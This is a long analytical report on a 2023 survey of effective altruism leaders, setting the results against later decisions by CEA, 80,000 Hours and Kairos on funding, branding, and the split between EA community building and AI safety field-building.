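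Three invitees listed too much reliance on Open Philanthropy, or too little variety among funders, as one of EA's mistakes. Zach Robinson and CEA's chief of staff later raised a similar concern in CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026, warning that "single points of failure" put the whole community at risk. They added that many organisations, including CEA, had never learned to raise money because they could always go to Open Philanthropy or FTX.

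Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). On 18 November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving (2025) said that its mission was unchanged and that it was putting greater emphasis on its goal of helping more funders increase their impact. Bringing in more donors could make EA less dependent on one fortune, but it would do less to reduce EA's dependence on one group of grantmakers if the new donors followed that group's advice.

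### What CEA has decided since

Several of CEA's later decisions resemble what invitees asked for in 2023, but that is not evidence that the survey caused them. The search committee for CEA's new chief executive had been open to someone who would focus only on AI. Robinson, who got the job, instead committed CEA to a "principles-first" approach and ruled out winding it down, breaking it up or renaming it.

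Robinson named four core principles. Scope sensitivity means treating a thousand lives saved as far more important than ten. A scout mindset means looking for the truth instead of defending one's own ideas. The other two are impartiality about whom to help and recognition that limited time and money force people to choose. He wrote that "EA is not AI safety", and that it is not longtermism or effective giving either. CEA still gives AI more attention than any other cause. On the main stages of its 2023 EA Global conferences, 64% of the sessions about specific causes dealt with existential risk, 21% with global health and development and 15% with animal welfare.

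The same post warns that people could cite surveys like this one as a reason to focus more on existential risk. CEA could then invite more people who work on it to the forum, and the next survey would favour it even more.

Robinson described leadership in EA as "stewardship". In *Three journeys for effective altruism*, he said that nobody controls EA, but that CEA should be one of its leaders and help others to lead. This might suit invitees who saw a leadership vacuum but did not want one person to fill it. He also said that by far the most common request he heard was for CEA to look after EA's communications and brand.

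In the survey's terms, CEA has since gone back to rowing. It deliberately put growth aside in 2024, then centred its 2025–26 strategy on growth, a better brand and more varied funding. Zach and Oscar argued that EA had let its critics define it by failing to tell its own story. They also thought opinion could still change because so few people knew what EA was. Estimates of how many Americans had heard of it ranged from about 20%, according to the pollster YouGov, to under 3% in a stricter analysis by Rethink Priorities. In the talk *From feelings to action* (2025), Robinson challenged the image of people in EA as "cold, uncaring, spreadsheet-obsessed robots" and presented EA's methods as a way of acting on compassion.

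*Building sustainable momentum* (Zach and Oscar, 2026) reported that 20–25% more people had engaged with CEA's programmes in 2025 than the year before, at each level of involvement. But CEA's efforts to improve the brand outside EA had "not yet translated into impactful outcomes". It ended the year with three communications staff instead of the seven it had hoped for. EA's reputation seemed to have stabilised, though CEA did not claim credit for this. The evidence came from research by Rethink Priorities from February to April 2025, which was too early to test the new strategy.

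By autumn 2026 the attacks on EA's reputation were mostly about AI. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the US Defense Department had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" after prominent figures called for slower AI development, and mentioned FTX only as background. In November, eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) quoted Robinson making the same distinction he had made in 2024. He said that AI safety got the most emphasis, but that it would be false to say EA was AI safety, and that global health had received much more money for years.

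## Community building and its relation to AI safety

CEA also asked the invitees how EA should divide its resources over the next five years between direct work and two kinds of meta work. On average, the 37 who answered gave 68.3% to direct work (SD 13.5), 23.5% to community and field-building (SD 12.3) and 8.3% to research on which causes to prioritise (SD 5.8). Field-building means recruiting people and creating institutions for one field, such as AI safety, rather than for EA as a whole.

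Under these answers, almost a third of EA's resources would go to meta work. A few invitees wanted to cap it at around 25% so that it wouldn't seem disproportionate, while a couple wanted more for community building by organisations such as CEA and 80,000 Hours. Attendees in 2024 gave meta work 15.7%, but this may not reflect a change of mind, because they were choosing from a long list of causes, whereas two of the three options in the 2023 question were kinds of meta work.

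The categories also overlap. An AI policy advocate who persuades officials to regulate AI may reduce the risk directly, but she also builds the field by introducing those officials to AI safety, since some of them may go on to work on it. Two invitees who wanted the same number of advocates could therefore have reported different splits. If a fifth of the 47% that invitees wanted for AI went to advocacy, counting it as meta work instead of direct work would shift the totals by more than nine points.

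### Building fields or building EA

The invitees leaned towards focusing more on particular fields, such as AI safety and effective global health, than on building EA, with an agreement score of 4.72 (SD 1.38, n = 39). Michel found a score of 4.1 (SD 1.6, n = 34) in the open community survey. The 0.6 gap is weak evidence that organisers and ordinary members disagreed, because it could be due to chance in groups this small.

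But the invitees did not want to give up EA's general conferences. CEA asked them to assume that there would still be three conferences a year like EA Global, and proposed replacing all three with conferences on particular causes, such as two on existential risk or AI and one on global health and farm animals. The proposal scored 3.13 (SD 1.62, n = 40). Because it would have replaced all three, someone who would happily have replaced one still had reason to disagree. Elsewhere in the survey, at least one invitee suggested cause-specific conferences. General conferences are useful to people who haven't yet chosen a cause and want to compare several.

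### Six statements on EA and AI safety

| Statement, in short | Agreement score | SD |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety should include many more people who are not into EA, as global health and animal welfare do | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| Most EA outreach should discuss AI safety as a cause | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| Most AI safety outreach should avoid presenting EA ideas or assuming EA frameworks | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| The top 20 universities should have separate EA and AI safety student groups | 5.4 | 1.3 |
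| "We" should try to make some EA principles a core part of the AI safety field | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| "We" should promote AI safety ideas more than other EA ideas | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Agreeing that AI safety should include more people from outside EA is easy, because it doesn't commit anyone in EA to act on it. Agreeing with the statements about outreach implies more of a commitment. Invitees wanted EA outreach to discuss AI safety but didn't want AI safety outreach to assume EA ideas.

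These views are compatible because the two kinds of outreach have different purposes. An introductory EA course is about which problems to work on, so leaving out the problem that many people in EA consider most important would mislead students. A machine learning student at a talk on AI safety can worry about AI systems that nobody can control without having a view on malaria nets or on how much distant strangers matter. A university could have both an EA group that spends a week on AI safety and an AI safety group that never mentions EA.

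Invitees disagreed more about whether to make EA principles, such as scope sensitivity, central to AI safety. Someone could support making them central and still want outreach without EA ideas, since researchers can learn to ask which risks are largest without hearing of EA. But one invitee worried that EA was passing on its standards with too little nuance to a new field with its own culture.

Respondents were lukewarm about promoting AI safety above other EA ideas, even though they wanted AI to get 47% of resources. The two answers can be consistent, because a cause can need a lot of money and researchers without needing most of EA's publicity. The statement was also ambiguous, since "more than other EA ideas" could mean more than any one of them or more than all of them combined.

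### The case for separation and the case for connection

Invitees who wanted more separation thought that conflating EA and AI safety could harm both. They argued that AI safety should not require EA assumptions, and that people in EA often had too narrow a view of it, which left out a lot of obviously good work. Two were concerned about CEA being involved in AI safety. Others cared more about honesty than about how separate the two were, and wanted people and projects to make clear whether they were promoting EA principles or AI safety.

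The community respondents made similar points. Seven wanted to keep EA and AI safety distinct, and four wanted separate infrastructure, such as an AI safety equivalent of CEA. Five worried that a close association would make outsiders sceptical and hinder work such as policy advocacy. Some were more worried about the effect on EA, where they thought AI had become so dominant that people working on other problems struggled. One suggested asking members of university groups whether they felt pressure to prioritise a particular cause.

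Some practical evidence supported separate outreach. An organiser reported in *AI safety field building vs EA CB* ("CB" stands for community building) that AI safety programmes at MIT had attracted about five times as many applications as EA programmes, with similar outreach. At Georgia Tech, according to *AI safety university groups*, about 30 of the 33 participants in an AI safety programme had never engaged with the university's EA group. Both are technical universities, where it is easy to interest students in AI, and many people who apply to a programme may not go on to a career in the field. But the results suggest that AI safety groups can reach people whom EA groups miss.

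*Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS* (AIS means AI safety) gave reasons for caution. The successful AI safety groups were only about a year old, were at top universities, and had a lot of resources and very talented organisers. EA groups had already shown they could last, and had a decent record of attracting people who think carefully about problems. They could also be a good source of organisers for AI safety groups.

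Two invitees thought EA could bring useful values and norms to AI safety, including rigorous prioritisation. Another disliked the idea of rebranding and wanted EA to own its history, including FTX, rather than have people move to AI safety for bad reasons. Some community respondents argued that AI safety was a cause like any other and benefited from contact with other causes. Another suggestion was that EA could be a "community of last resort" for neglected problems within AI safety once the main concerns became mainstream.

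Community respondents also brought up animal welfare, which CEA had used in its statement as an example of a field with many people from outside EA. They saw it as a warning, because tensions between advocates inside and outside EA had led to distrust. Bringing in more outsiders could make AI safety larger and more credible, but it would not guarantee that they would get along with the people already in the field.

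### What the AI safety experts thought

Most of the 19 experts surveyed by Justen and colleagues agreed that most EA-branded organisations wanting to contribute to AI safety should drop the EA brand. Most also thought that engaging with EA, for example by attending EA Global, generally improved people's AI safety work (mean 4.9, SD 1.0, 14 answers).

EA's ideas can be useful even if its name puts people off. About five experts said that sustained engagement with EA helped, citing good reasoning, sensible prioritisation and taking risks seriously. They also mentioned negative associations such as "cultiness", and the danger of steering promising researchers towards abstract or unproductive work. When Justen and colleagues asked how people outside EA who did important AI safety work viewed EA, the mean answer was 4.0 (n = 13), with favourable and unfavourable answers evenly split.

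The survey probably overstates how favourably experts view engaging with EA. Experts who think EA makes people's work worse are less likely to know CEA staff, and so less likely to have received the survey or replied to it. The same bias makes the answer about the brand more striking, since even a group that was probably friendly to EA wanted organisations to drop its name.

Like the invitees, the experts disagreed among themselves about whether to promote AI safety above other EA ideas and whether to make EA principles central to the field. Most supported separate student groups at the top 20 universities, but they were unsure about extending this to the top 100. Those who worked on governance agreed much more strongly that AI safety needed people from outside EA than those who worked on technical problems did. That would make sense, because governance depends on persuading officials with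 no connection to EA, but each group had only 11 people, and three belonged to both.

### The 2024 answers and 80,000 Hours' change of direction

Rethink Priorities asked about the same AI safety statements again at the 2024 forum. Agreement changed significantly on only one of them, that AI safety should be promoted more than other EA ideas, where it fell by over a point (p = 0.002). Attendees in 2024 leaned slightly against this statement, and those who disagreed tended to feel more strongly than those who agreed.

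This may not mean that anyone changed their mind, because the guest list had changed too. The lack of significant change on the other statements isn't good evidence of stability either. With only 25 respondents in 2024, a real shift of half a point would usually have gone undetected. Respondents again agreed most strongly that AI safety should include many more people from outside EA.

Less than two months after those results came out, 80,000 Hours, one of EA's best-known organisations, moved in the opposite direction. *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025), published on 20 March 2025, announced that the career-advice charity would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Bowerman, one of the 2023 invitees, wrote that companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030, and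 that there was still time to influence it before laws and norms were set. 80,000 Hours would keep its old articles online and still list some jobs in other fields, but it would do less EA community building and little or no research on careers unrelated to AI.

A commenter named Rocky found the new direction valuable but wished that 80,000 Hours had launched it under another name, because newer, smaller projects could not quickly replace a general careers service with thirteen years of trust and brand recognition. Staff at 80,000 Hours replied that they might still create a separate website, but that their existing one didn't reflect how urgent they thought AI was. That is a fair reason to change the website, but it doesn't address Rocky's concern about the gap left for other causes.

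Bowerman presented the change as an application of EA values, and 80,000 Hours (2026) still counts itself as part of the EA ecosystem, though it aims at a much wider audience. CEA chose instead to stay focused on principles. EA's main organisations are therefore split over the same question as the invitees were.

### Separate student groups

The invitees' support for separate student groups was followed by a clearer change. In April 2024, CEA announced that it would spin off its support for AI safety groups, which it described as "not inherently linked to EA". It had modelled that support mainly on its work with EA groups and found that not everything transferred well. Kairos, a new AI safety organisation, took over the resulting mentoring programme.

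Funding for EA groups then separated from funding for AI safety groups. Rose (2024) announced in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* that CEA would take over grants to EA groups while Open Philanthropy kept funding AI safety groups. In 2025, Open Philanthropy also passed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos, which now supports them through a programme called Pathfinder and refers EA groups to CEA.

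Rose also announced an end to new stipends for undergraduates who ran either kind of group. Open Philanthropy's surveys suggested that the stipends made organisers more effective, but that other students often viewed them negatively. Oliver Habryka thought it was a mistake to make less cost-effective grants to look frugal.

Pathfinder has since grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100, according to Kairos, so the worry that AI safety groups might not last now looks weaker. But Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. Their priorities for new groups included Duke, the University of Pennsylvania and Johns Hopkins. Separate AI safety groups can also still share a funder with EA groups. In 2026 Kairos raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open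 Philanthropy), which is also CEA's main funder.

### Whether community building needs long timelines

CEA asked how much the case for EA community building depended on a significant probability of "long" timelines, meaning that advanced AI would arrive after 2040. Student groups, for example, might seem less worthwhile if advanced AI is close, because students need time to become useful. The mean answer was 3.24 (SD 1.33, n = 29). If CEA used its usual scale from 1 to 7, invitees thought the case depended only moderately on long timelines.

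Several respondents said the value of community building depended on the kind. Recruiting experienced people into AI safety, or guiding donors towards it, could reduce risk even if advanced AI were ten years away. One invitee thought systems for communication and coordination would matter most in a short "crunch time". The AI safety experts disagreed about how much to hurry. About eight wanted the field to pace itself because opportunities would remain good for five to ten years. About five stressed the next few months for policy, and four or five stressed the next one to two years for the field as a whole.

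Kairos has since reported that even students can contribute quickly. It once estimated that the best people in its programmes would take one to three years to have an impact, so it considered redirecting its work. It now estimates five to nine months. This estimate covers only the people it considers most promising, roughly the top 30% in Pathfinder and the top 10% in its research mentorship programme, and people who move fast are probably more likely to be judged promising. Some were also dropping out of university to do direct work, so part of their speed came from taking greater personal risks.

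### Project ideas and what a national organiser still lacked

CEA collected dozens of ideas for new projects from the invitees. The ideas included a mid-career equivalent of 80,000 Hours, a guide to next steps in AI safety, an organisation to employ independent researchers, and a survey of promising people who had lost interest in EA. Some invitees also wanted organisations that would do for particular causes what CEA does for EA. Kairos has become something close to this for AI safety.

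CEA never asked invitees to rate each other's ideas, so the list can't show which ones had wide support. For example, one person proposed a longtermist incubator for new organisations, while another thought there were already too many incubators. One invitee also doubted that AI safety had enough openings to absorb many more recruits. Later evidence supports this concern. Kairos received 6,000 applications for a single round of its mentorship programme in 2026, and expected to accept well over 500 people.

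James Herbert, the Dutch organiser who found the results only slightly helpful, asked in his reply to michel how to divide meta work between lobbying, field-building, supporting social movements and developing networks. He could not work this out from the survey's 23.5% for community and field-building. He also asked how much to prioritise public relations, and whether to recruit more people or deepen the commitment of existing members. The survey's question about rowing and steering had helped him a little with this.

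The 2024 survey partly filled these gaps. On a scale from 1 to 7, attendees rated the value of recruiting people with leadership and strategy skills at 6.8, and people with philosophical training at 3.0. Their views on growth were less useful. The median attendee wanted about 20 million more people to visit EA's main websites in 2025, which would roughly double the number who had ever visited, but answers ranged from about 3 million to 4 billion.

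Herbert's last question was what to do with people in EA who wanted a high-impact career but whose talents didn't match the skills EA organisations said they needed. 80,000 Hours has probably made this harder for national organisers by turning towards AGI. It pointed to smaller careers services, such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, as places that could still help.
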